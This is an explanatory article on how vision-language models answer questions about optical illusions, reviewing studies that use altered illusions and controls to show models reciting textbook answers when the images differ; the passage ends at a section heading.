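# Vision-language models that report illusions in images containing none

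## What an illusion is, and how a model answers a question about a picture

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use these models to read charts, describe photographs and answer questions about pictures. Researchers have tested them on optical illusions since at least 2023. Many of these tests include the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two circles of the same size sit side by side, one surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. To most people, the circle surrounded by small ones looks bigger.

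If the figure is redrawn so that one of the two central circles really is bigger, with both rings kept, many models still answer yes when asked whether the circles are equal in size. Some add that the circles only look different. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, put questions of this kind to five leading models of the time, using the Ebbinghaus figure and five other classic illusions. They showed each figure in its textbook form and in a modified form that reversed the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 92.17% of the textbook figures and 5.05% of the modified ones. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4V, made the same kind of mistake in *HallusionBench* (2023), a set of test questions about images. It answered that two orange circles "appear to be the same size" when they differed.

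### One figure and its variants

*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) borrows the psychologist R. H. Day's 1984 definition of visual illusions as "consistent and persistent" mismatches between the physical world and the way consciousness represents it. The Ebbinghaus illusion is consistent because it misleads most viewers in the same direction, and persistent because it still misleads them when they look again. A classic figure like this, in which things look different from how they are, is an *original illusion*.

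The figure has two parts, a *target* and an *inducer*. The target is the part the question is about, which in the two-circle version means both central circles. The inducer is the part that causes the false appearance, here the rings around them. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on neural networks, draws the figure as a red target circle surrounded by white "flankers". A network that judged size as people do would overestimate a target among small flankers and underestimate one among big flankers.

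An *altered illusion* resembles the original, but things in it are as they look. In the Ebbinghaus case, the rings stay, but one target both is and looks larger. Studies use several names for such images. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024), which made them the main object of an experiment, calls them illusion-illusions, while *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls them perturbed images. A fair test needs a difference that people notice, because a person would also miss a very slight difference in size.

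A *control image* removes or disables the inducers. For the Ebbinghaus figure, that means two circles without rings. Ullman argues that controls are needed because a model might call two unequal lengths equal only because it gives that answer for any two lines, in which case its failure on the altered figure would not be evidence about illusions. The targets in a control can match or differ, and both kinds are useful. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew some controls with a real difference of 10% and showed them in October 2026 to two current Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. On the Ebbinghaus controls, the models picked the larger circle in almost every trial, so they can easily detect a difference of that size.

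A *counterfactual image* is a picture of a familiar thing with one well-known feature changed, such as a dog with five legs. The altered Ebbinghaus figure is also a counterfactual image, because the best-known fact about the original figure is that its central circles match. Vo and colleagues therefore put both kinds of picture in one test set.

A person who measures the circles in the original figure believes they are equal but still sees one as bigger. This is *recalcitrant perception*, an appearance that persists even though the perceiver believes it is false. A model that calls the circles in an altered figure equal makes nearly the opposite mistake, because its answer fits the common belief about the original figure but conflicts with the image it was given.

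### From picture to text

A typical vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The companies behind the best-known commercial models publish little about their designs, so the details below come from open models.

The vision encoder processes the image first. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the most common design, in which the encoder cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, perhaps 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of network that language models also use, then updates each patch's vector with information from the other patches. A vector that at first represented only part of a target's edge can therefore come to include information about the ring around that target.

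*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The image measures 896 by 896 pixels and each patch 14 by 14, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. Suppose one Ebbinghaus target is 100 pixels wide and the other 110. The 10-pixel difference is narrower than a single patch, and it can reach the language model only as a difference in the numbers in a few of those vectors. It is not necessarily lost, but the language model never receives anything like a diameter.

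A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector of a fixed length. The projector then converts the image vectors to that length. In Gemma 3, the projector is a single linear map, in effect one matrix multiplication. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it is a small two-layer network that also merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3-VL also sends vectors from several depths of the encoder into corresponding layers of the language model.

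From here on the picture has no special status. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the image vectors simply sit in the language model's context like the vectors of any other token. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the same arrangement for another family of models: a row of image tokens, followed by the tokens of the question. The language model processes the whole row and assigns a probability to every token that might come next:

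p(next token | image vectors, question, answer so far)

The model picks a token, adds it to the row and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. For the Ebbinghaus question, the result depends on whether "Yes" or "No" has the higher probability when the answer begins. The procedure doesn't require the model to compare the two circles. The network may have learned to compare them internally, and a model that writes out its reasoning or calls image-processing software can compare them openly, but the model will answer whether or not it compares them.

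### Where a prior can enter

A *prior* is what the model has learned to expect before it takes this image into account. A *prior-matching answer* is right for the familiar version but wrong for the image shown. For the altered Ebbinghaus figure, "Yes, they are the same size" is the prior-matching answer.

Learned associations most obviously enter through the language model. Developers usually train it on text first and connect it to a vision encoder afterwards, though some train on text and images together from the start. Vo and colleagues point out that a model learns a good deal about how things look from text alone, such as that chickens have two legs and that the flag of the United States has 50 stars. They expect a vision-language model to inherit these associations whichever way it is trained. In the formula above, the question and the identity of the figure may already favour "Yes",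 whatever the image vectors contain about size.

The vision encoder's training is another possible source. *A failure of Imagination* reports that the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL was first trained with an objective in the style of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. A caption such as "the Ebbinghaus illusion" fits the original and the altered figure equally well, so it teaches the encoder to recognize the figure but not to register whether the targets match. This is an inference from the objective, and an encoder may still learn to register precise sizes.

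A later stage trains the connected parts together on questions and answers about images. If the Ebbinghaus figure appears in this training data with the answer "the same size", the model can get the example right by linking the rings to the answer. A model that did this would use the rings to identify the figure and give its stock answer, whereas in people the rings distort the apparent size of the target.

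This assumes that famous illusions appear in the training data with their answers attached, which is probably true. Vo's textbook notes that developers train these models on millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web, and hardly anyone puts an Ebbinghaus figure on a web page except to explain it. The explanation nearly always includes the fact that the two circles are the same size. Pages that show the figure with unequal circles, labelled as unequal, must be rare. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it hard for researchers to tell whether a model's response to a classical illusion comes from looking at the image or from recalling a description of it.

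Developers rarely release their training data, so the evidence is indirect but strong. Watanabe and colleagues showed several models three classic illusions, the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures, and asked for their names. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named each figure correctly in all 20 trials. The study also included a little-known illusion, in which a slanted line segment points at one of a column of dots, and four models never named it in a combined 80 trials. Open models can be far worse at naming even the classic figures. Qwen2.5-VL-32B named the Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff figures in 2 trials out of 20 and the Kanizsa figure in none. Vo and colleagues tested recognition of the Ebbinghaus figure more directly. They showed their five models the unmodified illusions, and all five could give the name, the question that usually goes with the figure, and the standard answer,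 "Yes".

A model sometimes explains the illusion as well as answering the question. In *HallusionBench*, GPT-4V received an original Chubb illusion, in which two patches of the same shade look different against different backgrounds. It correctly called the patches identical and added, "This illusion highlights how context can influence our perception."

### What each kind of image can show

GPT-4V answered correctly on the Chubb figure, but it is impossible to tell whether it compared the patches. The table illustrates this problem with the Ebbinghaus figure. It lists four idealised ways of answering the question "Are the two central circles the same size?" and the answer each would produce.

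| How the answer arises | Original illusion (circles equal) | Altered illusion (circles differ) | Control without rings (circles equal) | Control without rings (circles differ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model measures the circles | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The model recognises the figure and recites "they are the same size" | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes | No |
| The model cannot make out the difference and says yes to any two circles | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes | Yes (wrong) |
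| The model reports how the figure looks to a person | No (wrong) | No | Yes | No |

On the original illusion, a model gives the correct answer whether it measures, recites, or cannot tell the circles apart. Only the altered illusion distinguishes a model that measures from one that recites. The control in which the circles differ is needed to distinguish a model that recites from one that cannot tell the circles apart. Real models will not fit these rows exactly, since a model may recite on one figure and measure on another, or treat a bare pair of circles as if it were the famous figure.

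Early work ran into this limit. Zhang and colleagues showed each model a pair of images, one with inducers and one without. The two objects to be compared were identical in both images, and they counted a model that answered "same" both times as faithful to reality. That label was reasonable given the images, but it would also have applied to a model that had merely learned that the objects in illusions are always the same.

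Averages can hide the difference even when a test includes altered figures. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 48.61% over original and modified illusions together, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 54.29%. Both scores are close to what guessing would produce. But GPT-4.1's score combines near-perfect answers on the originals with near-total failure on the modified versions, as would be expected from reciting. Sun and colleagues found the same split in the later GPT-5, which scored 91.72% on originals and 4.45% on altered images. Sonnet 3.7 did better on the modified figures (65.91%) than on the originals (42.68%). It may have tended to report the illusion as a person would, or it may only have tended to answer "no". Telling which would require a control with equal circles.

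## The first test: classic illusions redrawn so that nothing deceives

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, ran his experiment on altered illusions in December 2024. He took ten classic illusions and made an altered version of each, plus a control for all but one. With the originals, this came to 29 images. The table lists the originals and the question asked about each.

| Original illusion | What people see | Question |
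|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer arrows | Two shafts of equal length look unequal | "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" |
| Grid | Grey blobs seem to appear where the white lines cross | "Are there small gray squares in this image?" |
| Duck-rabbit | One drawing passes for either animal | "Is this the head of a rabbit, or the head of a duck?" |
| Ebbinghaus | Two equal circles look unequal | "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?" |
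| Checker shadow | Two equally bright squares look light and dark because of a cylinder's shadow | "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" |
| Impossible elephant | Viewers cannot settle how many legs it has | "How many legs does this elephant have?" |
| Kanizsa triangle | Separate fragments suggest a triangle that nobody drew | "How many triangles are in this image?" |
| Café wall | Straight horizontal lines look bent | "Are the horizontal lines crooked or straight?" |
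| Cornsweet edge | A gradient between two blocks makes one look brighter | "Which block is brighter, the top or the bottom?" |
| Confetti | Circles of the same hue look differently coloured | "What color are the circles?" |

The alterations were large. In the altered Müller-Lyer figure, one shaft was far longer than the other. The altered grid had real grey blobs, and the lines in the altered café wall really were crooked. An ordinary duck replaced the duck-rabbit, and an ordinary elephant replaced the impossible one. The controls were even plainer, and the one for the Kanizsa question was a single triangle.

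Ullman tested eight models. Three were leading commercial models at the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini), and five were open models (MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5). In a second round, Ullman began each question with the words "In the following visual illusion".

Ullman gave an answer 1 if it matched a human-like response and 0 if it did not. Scoring by accuracy wouldn't work for the original illusions, because a model that finds no grey blobs in the original grid is correct about the image, but a person would report seeing them. He meant his scoring to be lenient. On an original illusion, a model could earn the point by reporting the false appearance ("the red circle is bigger") or by saying that the picture was an illusion, so the score doesn't distinguish between these two responses. On altered versions and controls, it had to report what a person would see, which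 was also the truth.

He also worked out what four imaginary respondents would score. People would get 1 on all three kinds of image, by definition. A model that recognises famous illusions but mistakes similar pictures for them would get 1 on the originals, 0 on the altered versions and 1 on the controls. A model that always reports the physical facts would get 0, 1 and 1, because it would call the original Müller-Lyer shafts equal. The last respondent would give the same answer to every picture. It would get all three Müller-Lyer images right if that answer was that the blue line is longer, and none if it was red, so over many figures it would average about 0.5 on every kind of image.

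### What the models answered

None of the eight models scored like a person. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the original illusions, but they also called most of the altered versions illusions. They called many of the controls illusions too, which a model that only mistook similar pictures for famous ones would not have done. This result surprised Ullman, who had not designed the controls to look like illusions. He gives examples from the café wall, Cornsweet and checker shadow questions, where a model described a plain picture as if it were a trick.

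The five open models gave mixed answers. Some did worse than the leading three on the originals and better on the altered versions, but they also got many of the controls wrong, which weakens the case that they were reporting the physical facts. Ullman concluded that they came closest to the respondent whose answer doesn't depend on the picture.

In the second round, with the added words, the three leading models called all or nearly all of the altered versions illusions. They also did much worse on the controls, while the open models' results hardly changed. The added words are false for the altered versions, so a model that calls them illusions may be repeating the user's claim rather than relying on memory. The first round is better evidence of reliance on memory because none of its questions mentioned an illusion. Even there, the wording may have been a hint, since people seldom ask whether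 horizontal lines are crooked or straight unless they are looking at a café wall illusion.

### The inference, and a parallel in word puzzles

Ullman uses an altered version of the Müller-Lyer arrows to argue that a model may describe the original as a person would without seeing it as a person does. If the model still calls the shafts equal when one is far longer, its answer doesn't depend on their lengths. Its answer to the original, which looks much the same, probably didn't either. He thinks the model more likely matched the picture to similar material from its training. He concedes that people who know the checker shadow illusion might do something similar and say at a glance that the two squares in an altered version are equally bright, but they would realise their mistake on a closer look.

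He compares the altered illusions to well-known word puzzles changed to make them trivial. In one, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, gave the boat three secure compartments, so everything could cross in one trip. Gemini 1.0 Pro still worked out what to leave on the shore, writing that the wolf could stay with the goat "because the cabbage is no longer a threat".

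Another of their questions resembles the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door before offering the player a chance to switch. In the altered version, the host opens no door, so switching gives no advantage. Claude 3 Opus identified the question as the Monty Hall problem and answered that switching is always better. A third question asks for the best way to find the fastest of six horses. The obvious answer is to race them all at once. GPT-4 Turbo instead split them into groups and planned several races to find the top three. That is the task in a popular interview puzzle, which has 25 horses and a track that holds five.

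Williams and Huckle attribute these answers to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the published puzzles and solutions too closely. The best of seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 38% on 30 questions, while 14 people averaged 86%. These overall scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than the individual answers are, because only 12 of the questions were puzzles of this kind, and a question could enter the set only if at least one of the models had failed it.

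*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test that gives better evidence. It used 97 well-known puzzles, each made trivial with as few changes as possible. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They cannot, and the proof takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles but only 19.6% of the trivial ones. OpenAI's later o3 model did much better, solving 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the trivial ones.

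A model could fail the trivial versions because it remembers the originals or because it can't do the reasoning. To separate the two, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change teams. All nine models did better on the rewritten versions, with GPT-4o going from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The familiar wording therefore explains some of the failures but not all of them, since GPT-4o still got nearly half of the rewritten puzzles wrong.

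These puzzles contain no pictures, so poor vision cannot explain the failures. They show that a language model can give a remembered answer to a changed question even when the text states the change in full. They do not establish that the same thing happened with Ullman's images, where the models also had to see the change.

### What poor eyesight would produce

Poor perception alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini did well on the originals and badly on the altered versions. A model that couldn't make out the lengths of the Müller-Lyer shafts might pick a colour at random when asked which is longer. Across many such figures, it would then average about 0.5 on originals, altered versions and controls alike. Or it might always say that the shafts are equal, and score 0 on all three unless it also mentioned an illusion. Poor perception alone is a better explanation for the results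 of the five open models.

Poor perception combined with memorised answers is harder to rule out. A model might recognise the arrowheads, fail to make out the shafts and give the textbook answer. It would then score 1 on the original and 0 on the altered version, just like a model that registers the difference and ignores it. Only the controls could distinguish the two, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini failed many of them, so Ullman's scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

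Other features of the experiment count against poor perception as the explanation. The differences were large, and four of the ten questions ask which of two things is longer, bigger or brighter. A model that couldn't tell would most naturally name one of them. To say that the two are equal and only look different, it needs a reason to reject the question's premise, and a remembered explanation of the illusion would supply one. Memory is therefore the more likely source of those answers, though the model may also have seen the picture poorly.

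*HallusionBench*, which used edited illusions more than a year before Ullman, shows both kinds of failure. It has 72 yes-or-no questions about original illusions and 72 about edited ones. In one pair, the original is a grid of white lines between red blocks, and the edited version has real grey points where the lines cross. GPT-4V answered that the edited picture had no grey points and that the user must be thinking of the Hermann grid illusion. LLaVA-1.5 reported grey points in both pictures, which was correct only for the edited one. In another pair, which shows two yellow lines, LLaVA-1.5 called the lines unequal when they were equal and equal when one was longer. GPT-4V called them equal both times and described the illusion.

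These examples suggest that GPT-4V relied on memory and that LLaVA-1.5 had trouble perceiving the images, and *HallusionBench* interprets them the same way. The benchmark's scores don't separate the two problems as clearly. As Ullman points out, a model could score low in the illusion category by failing on the originals or on the edited versions. The benchmark was not designed to use the edited versions as a separate test.

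*HallusionBench* attributes an individual failure to what the model has memorised if the model is right about the original picture and gives the same answer for the edited one. But a model that can't see the difference and says "yes" to everything gets the same diagnosis whenever "yes" is right for the original. This is a real risk, since LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers across the whole benchmark was 27 percentage points too high.

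Yes-or-no scoring can also hide mistakes. In one edited picture, a vertical line is shorter than a horizontal one. When asked whether the two were the same length, GPT-4V correctly answered "No", but then said that the vertical line appeared longer. In another pair of pictures, the question is whether the right-hand grey box is larger than the left. The boxes are equal in the original, and the right-hand one is smaller in the edited version, so "No" is correct for both and a model can get both right without noticing the edit.

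Current models see well enough that poor vision is unlikely to explain failures on plain differences. Watanabe's controls with a real 10% difference covered 11 illusions, including the Ebbinghaus figure. Across all 11, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the correct side in at least 99% of calls. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 100% of calls when it could reason before answering and in 77% when it could not. This doesn't prove that the models of 2024 could see Ullman's differences, but his were much larger.

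Watanabe's newly drawn pictures produced the same surprising result as Ullman's controls. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see a triangle because the wedges cut out of the discs face inward. Watanabe turned the cuts outward, which removes the triangle, but the two Claude models still reported one in 90% to 100% of calls. They also said that a version of the Ouchi pattern moved or shimmered, although it lacked the contrast in orientation that makes the real pattern seem to move. In a check before the main experiment, the models named the illusion and its "typical" answer in their summarized reasoning before replying, which is consistent with recognition without comparison. However, these controls keep the overall shape of the famous figures, so they are more likely than a plain triangle to make a model recognize the illusion.

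### Small samples and a larger benchmark

Ullman describes his study as a demonstration that the phenomenon exists, and its design supports little more than that. He used at most ten images of each kind, so one answer changes a model's average by about 0.1. He scored the answers himself. He tested no people, so the perfect human score is an assumption, though a safe one for differences this plain. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish* (2025) later compared models with human participants on genuine and fake illusions. Ullman also made only one altered version of each illusion, so his study cannot show how large a change must be before a model's answer changes. Sun and colleagues later varied the size of the change. The commercial models were being updated around the time Ullman tested them, and all eight are now old.

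*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection of 1,051 images. Most are photographs that mislead through camera angle or alignment, such as one of a man who seems to drink from a giant can. Only 19 are "trap illusions", the paper's term for altered versions of classic illusions. Two people answered questions about a sample of 200 images, which would have included about four traps.

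The true-or-false results give Ullman less support than they seem to, because GPT-4o's score on the traps is a poor measure of whether it noticed the alterations. GPT-4o was right on 76.53% of questions about classic illusions and 50% of questions about traps, while the two people got every trap question right. But *IllusionBench+* counts a trap as containing an illusion, so a model that correctly says there is no illusion is marked wrong. Four open models that answer "True" to nearly everything each scored 52.63% on the traps, slightly above GPT-4o.

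The multiple-choice results are no more useful. Ten of the twelve models have the same score for traps as for colour-blindness plates, to the last decimal, almost certainly because someone copied the wrong column.

In a third task, the models had to say whether the picture contained an illusion and, if so, what caused it. Another language model compared each reply with a reference description and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points. GPT-4o averaged 1.08 on classic illusions, the highest score of any model, and 0 on the traps. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.02 and 0.42. Several weaker models also scored 0 on the traps, so the zero alone doesn't show that GPT-4o was reciting.

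The wording of the models' answers is better evidence. One test image is based on the Jastrow illusion, in which two identical curved shapes lie one above the other and the lower one looks larger. In the altered version, the lower shape really is larger. GPT-4o named the illusion and wrote that the lower shape looked larger but that the two were "actually the same size". Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly described the shapes as different but still called the picture a geometric illusion. It reversed the usual explanation, writing that the shapes appeared identical but were not.

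## Asking what is there and asking how it looks

GPT-4o said that the lower shape in the altered Jastrow figure looked larger and that the two shapes were the same size. Only the first claim was true. A question such as "Which is bigger?" could be a *physical question*, which is about how the figure is, or an *appearance question*, which is about how it looks. For the original Ebbinghaus figure, the right answer to the physical question is "neither", and the right answer to the appearance question is "the one among the small circles".

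This ambiguity affects only results on the original illusions, including Ullman's. In an altered Ebbinghaus figure, the bigger circle also looks bigger, so "they are the same size" is wrong whether the question asks what is there or how it looks. The failures Ullman found on altered figures are therefore real.

Pictures of scenes add another ambiguity. Three cars on a road may take up the same area on the page while the farthest one looks the largest. The question "Which car is the largest?" could be about the page, where the cars are all the same size, or about the street, where the farthest car is the largest because a distant car has to be bigger to fill the same area. An earlier benchmark accepted only the answer that the cars are the same size.

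### Both questions about the same figure

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, removed both ambiguities. They drew only flat, abstract shapes and asked two questions about each figure, such as "Which red circle is bigger?" and "Which red circle appears bigger?" The possible answers were the left one, the right one, or both the same. For the physical question, they told the model to choose "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you". For the appearance question, they told it to ignore what it thought the figure was really like.

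For each of 15 illusions, they drew two originals, which differed slightly in angle or colour, and two altered versions, which they call fake illusions. Each of the four images had its own control without inducers. In the altered Ebbinghaus figure, the left circle was bigger and also had the ring that makes a circle look bigger, so the illusion exaggerated a real difference.

Fifty-two people answered both questions about a sample of 68 images, and Shinozaki and colleagues took the most common answer to each question as the human answer. They removed the Ponzo figure, in which converging lines are supposed to make two equal lines look unequal, because only 28.9% of the participants saw a difference in the version they were shown. That left 14 illusions and 112 images.

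The table shows how often each model and the majority of participants got both questions right. The counts in brackets were calculated from the percentages.

| Images | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illusions | 75.0% (21 of 28) | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 62.5% |
| Altered illusions, if the model had passed the original | 14.3% (3 of 21) | 0% (0 of 17) | 100% |
| Controls for those altered illusions | 52.4% (11 of 21) | 11.8% (2 of 17) | 100% |

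GPT-4o did better than people on the originals. Whenever most people got an original wrong, their mistake was to give the false appearance as the physical fact. This happened most often with colours. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, got both questions right on at most 10.7% of the originals, and Shinozaki and colleagues didn't test them further.

The second row doesn't give the models' accuracy on altered illusions in general. It leaves out every altered figure whose original the model had failed, so it estimates a conditional probability:

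P(both answers right on the altered figure | both answers right on the original)

This is sensible to measure because a model that fails both figures may simply process images poorly. But it also selects the illusions the model has learned best, which are the ones it is most likely to recite. The samples are small too. Each illusion has two nearly identical drawings, so Claude 3.5's 17 cases may represent as few as nine illusions.

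In almost all the errors on the altered figures, the model answered the appearance question correctly and the physical question wrongly. GPT-4o did this in 17 of its 21 cases and Claude 3.5 in 16 of 17. For the Ebbinghaus figure, this means saying that the left circle appears bigger but that both are the same size, which is the textbook description of the original figure. Showing the models a worked example first, or having them evaluate their own answers step by step, made little difference. GPT-4o's score on the altered figures stayed between 10.0% and 21.4%, and Claude 3.5's between 0% and 11.1%.

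The controls complicate this explanation. GPT-4o did much better without the inducers, as expected if it were reciting famous illusions. Claude 3.5 hardly improved, getting both questions right on only 2 of 17 controls, even though nothing left in the pictures suggested a famous illusion. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to say two shapes are the same, and they call for further research.

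A general habit of answering "same" doesn't fit Claude 3.5's errors, however. A model with that habit would also answer that the shapes look the same, but Claude 3.5 answered the appearance question correctly on all 17 controls, so it evidently detected the differences. It answered "same" only when asked about the physical fact. The instructions may have encouraged this, since telling a model to disregard how a figure appears suggests that the appearance is false.

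The controls for the original illusions are consistent with this. Their targets really were alike, and Claude 3.5 always got the physical question right. But it got the appearance question wrong on a quarter of them, which for two equal circles means saying that one looks bigger. So on both kinds of control, it sometimes answered the two questions differently when the answers should have matched. It may have treated any abstract figure that came with these instructions as an illusion.

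### Eight ways of asking

Both of these models were old by late 2026. Watanabe's study used two much newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and many more images. Watanabe drew 25 classic illusions, including 11 geometric figures, and asked about each image at eight levels of instruction. The table lists the levels for the Müller-Lyer figure, with Watanabe's numbering.

| Level | What the model is told first | What the question is about |
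|---|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact: one line is slightly longer | Which line looks longer |
| 0 | Nothing | Which line looks longer |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances | Which line looks longer |
| 2 | Nothing | Which line is actually longer |
| 3 | That the figure is an illusion | Which line looks longer |
| 4 | That it is an illusion of length | Which line looks longer |
| 5 | The name of the illusion | Which line looks longer |
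| 6 | The truth: the lines are the same length | Which line looks longer |

Only level 2 is a physical question. Each illusion had a normal figure, a reversed figure and a control, with four drawings of each, for a total of 300 images. Watanabe worded each level in three ways and asked each model every question 16 times, in separate conversations that allowed one-word answers. He tested both models with and without reasoning before the answer, and collected 460,800 answers in all.

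For 13 of the illusions, the answer names one of two sides or says that they are the same. In these cases, reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side. If the arrowheads in the normal Müller-Lyer figure make the top line look longer, those in the reversed figure make the bottom line look longer. This allows Watanabe to distinguish an effect of the arrowheads from a mere preference for the word "top". His measure, D, is the share of side answers that name the side favoured by the illusion:

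D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

Suppose that two imaginary models each see the normal and the reversed figure 100 times.

| | Normal figure (top looks longer) | Reversed figure (bottom looks longer) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that likes to say "top" | 60 top, 0 bottom, 40 same | 60 top, 0 bottom, 40 same | 60 / (60 + 60) = 0.5 |
| Model whose answers follow the arrowheads | 60 top, 10 bottom, 30 same | 20 top, 50 bottom, 30 same | 110 / (110 + 30) = 0.79 |

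A D of 0.5 means that the inducers have no consistent effect on which side the model names. Because D excludes "same" answers, a model that gave 198 of them and named the illusion side twice would have a D of 1. Watanabe therefore counts an effect as driven by the image only if at least 10% of the answers name a side and the 95% confidence interval for D lies above 0.5.

The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether the viewer sees a triangle. Reversing the inducers doesn't change the expected answer here, so Watanabe compares the illusions with the controls instead:

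Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed figures − share of illusion answers on controls

If a model reports a triangle in 90% of its answers about the illusions and 10% of those about the controls, Δ is 0.8. If it reports one in 90% of its answers about both, Δ is 0, and the answer probably depends on the general look of the figure. In the Hering figure, radiating lines make straight lines look bowed. Sonnet without reasoning had a Δ of 1.00 on this figure at level 0, so it always gave the illusion answer with the inducers and never without them.

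### When the question is about the physical fact

At level 2, the models rarely gave the illusion answer. Sonnet gave it 0.4% of the time without reasoning and 0.6% with reasoning. Haiku gave it 13% of the time without reasoning and 3% with reasoning.

These scores are good, but they cover only original illusions and their reversed counterparts. In both, the physical answer is the textbook answer, so a model could recite it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also rarely missed the physical fact on the originals, but they got it wrong on nearly all the altered versions.

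The controls with a real 10% difference show that the models can usually detect a difference of that size. The weakest results were for Shepard's tables, two tabletops of identical shape that look different, where the four settings averaged 73%. But Watanabe reports these results for level 0, an appearance question. Claude 3.5 also answered the appearance question correctly on its controls, but failed when asked about the physical fact. Watanabe doesn't report whether the newer models fail in the same way, but he has released all the answers, so anyone can check.

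An unfamiliar illusion is a better test of whether a physical question makes a model measure the image, since the model can't recall the answer. Watanabe and colleagues showed people and models a slanted line that, if extended, would hit the top dot in a column of 11. They asked which dot the line would hit, a question about geometry rather than appearance. On average, the 131 people chose position 4.65, counting from the top, and only six chose the top dot. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the right answer in 2 of 299 trials.

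This fits the idea that models do well on the physical question about famous figures partly because they know the answer. But the comparison is loose, because the models were different and extending a line across a gap is harder than comparing two lines. The result also doesn't establish that the models share the human bias, although all five erred in the same direction as people. When the correct answer is the top dot, a model can only err downwards, so even one that guessed near the middle would look biased. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future tests put the correct dot in the middle of the column.

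### When the question is about the appearance

The illusion answers returned when Watanabe asked how the figures looked. Telling the models that a figure was an illusion, what kind it was or what it was called did not reduce these answers, and neither did telling them the truth. At level 6, the models gave the illusion answer in 71% to 89% of cases across the four settings. Among the appearance questions, only the warning at level 1 lowered the rate, and it lowered it most when the models could reason first.

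Part of the high rate at level 6 probably comes from the wording. "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" sounds like a request to name a line. D is more informative here because it leaves out the answer "same" and cancels any preference for one side. For Sonnet with reasoning, D was 0.81 at level 0 and 0.85 at level 6. On the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures it was 1.00 at both levels, so every answer that named a side followed the inducers. Haiku with reasoning had similar averages, 0.79 and 0.77. Without reasoning, Haiku's D stayed close to 0.5.

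Taking both measures together, Watanabe found that at level 6, Sonnet showed an effect driven by the image in 16 of the 25 illusions with reasoning and 13 without. Haiku showed one in 14 with reasoning and 6 without. The Jastrow figure and the vertical-horizontal illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a flat one, produced no such effect in any setting.

A high D shows that the model used the inducers in the image, but it doesn't show that the targets looked different to the model in any sense. A model that has learned the rule "a circle among small circles looks bigger" only has to find the small circles and name the target they surround, so its answer changes when the rings change places. Shinozaki and colleagues make this point about the Ebbinghaus figure, which is why they included altered illusions. Watanabe accepts that his data can't distinguish a human-like effect from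 learned descriptions of how people see these figures. This uncertainty also limits what we can conclude from the models' answers after being told the truth.

The false fact at level −1 tests whether the model follows a statement over the image. On the illusions, Watanabe always told the model that the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger. Most answers that named a side still named the illusion side, with a D between 0.81 and 0.87. On the controls, where he chose the false side at random, Sonnet named the stated side in 84% of the answers that named a side. Sonnet therefore tends to follow the statement when the image favours neither side, but not when there are inducers.

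Haiku's results need a different explanation. Without reasoning, it tended to name the side that the statement had not mentioned, doing so in 69% of its side answers on the controls, apparently because it treated "even so" as signaling a contrast. On the illusions, the unmentioned side was always the illusion side, so a model that favored the unmentioned side would give the illusion answer without using the inducers.

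### Controls that drew the illusion answer

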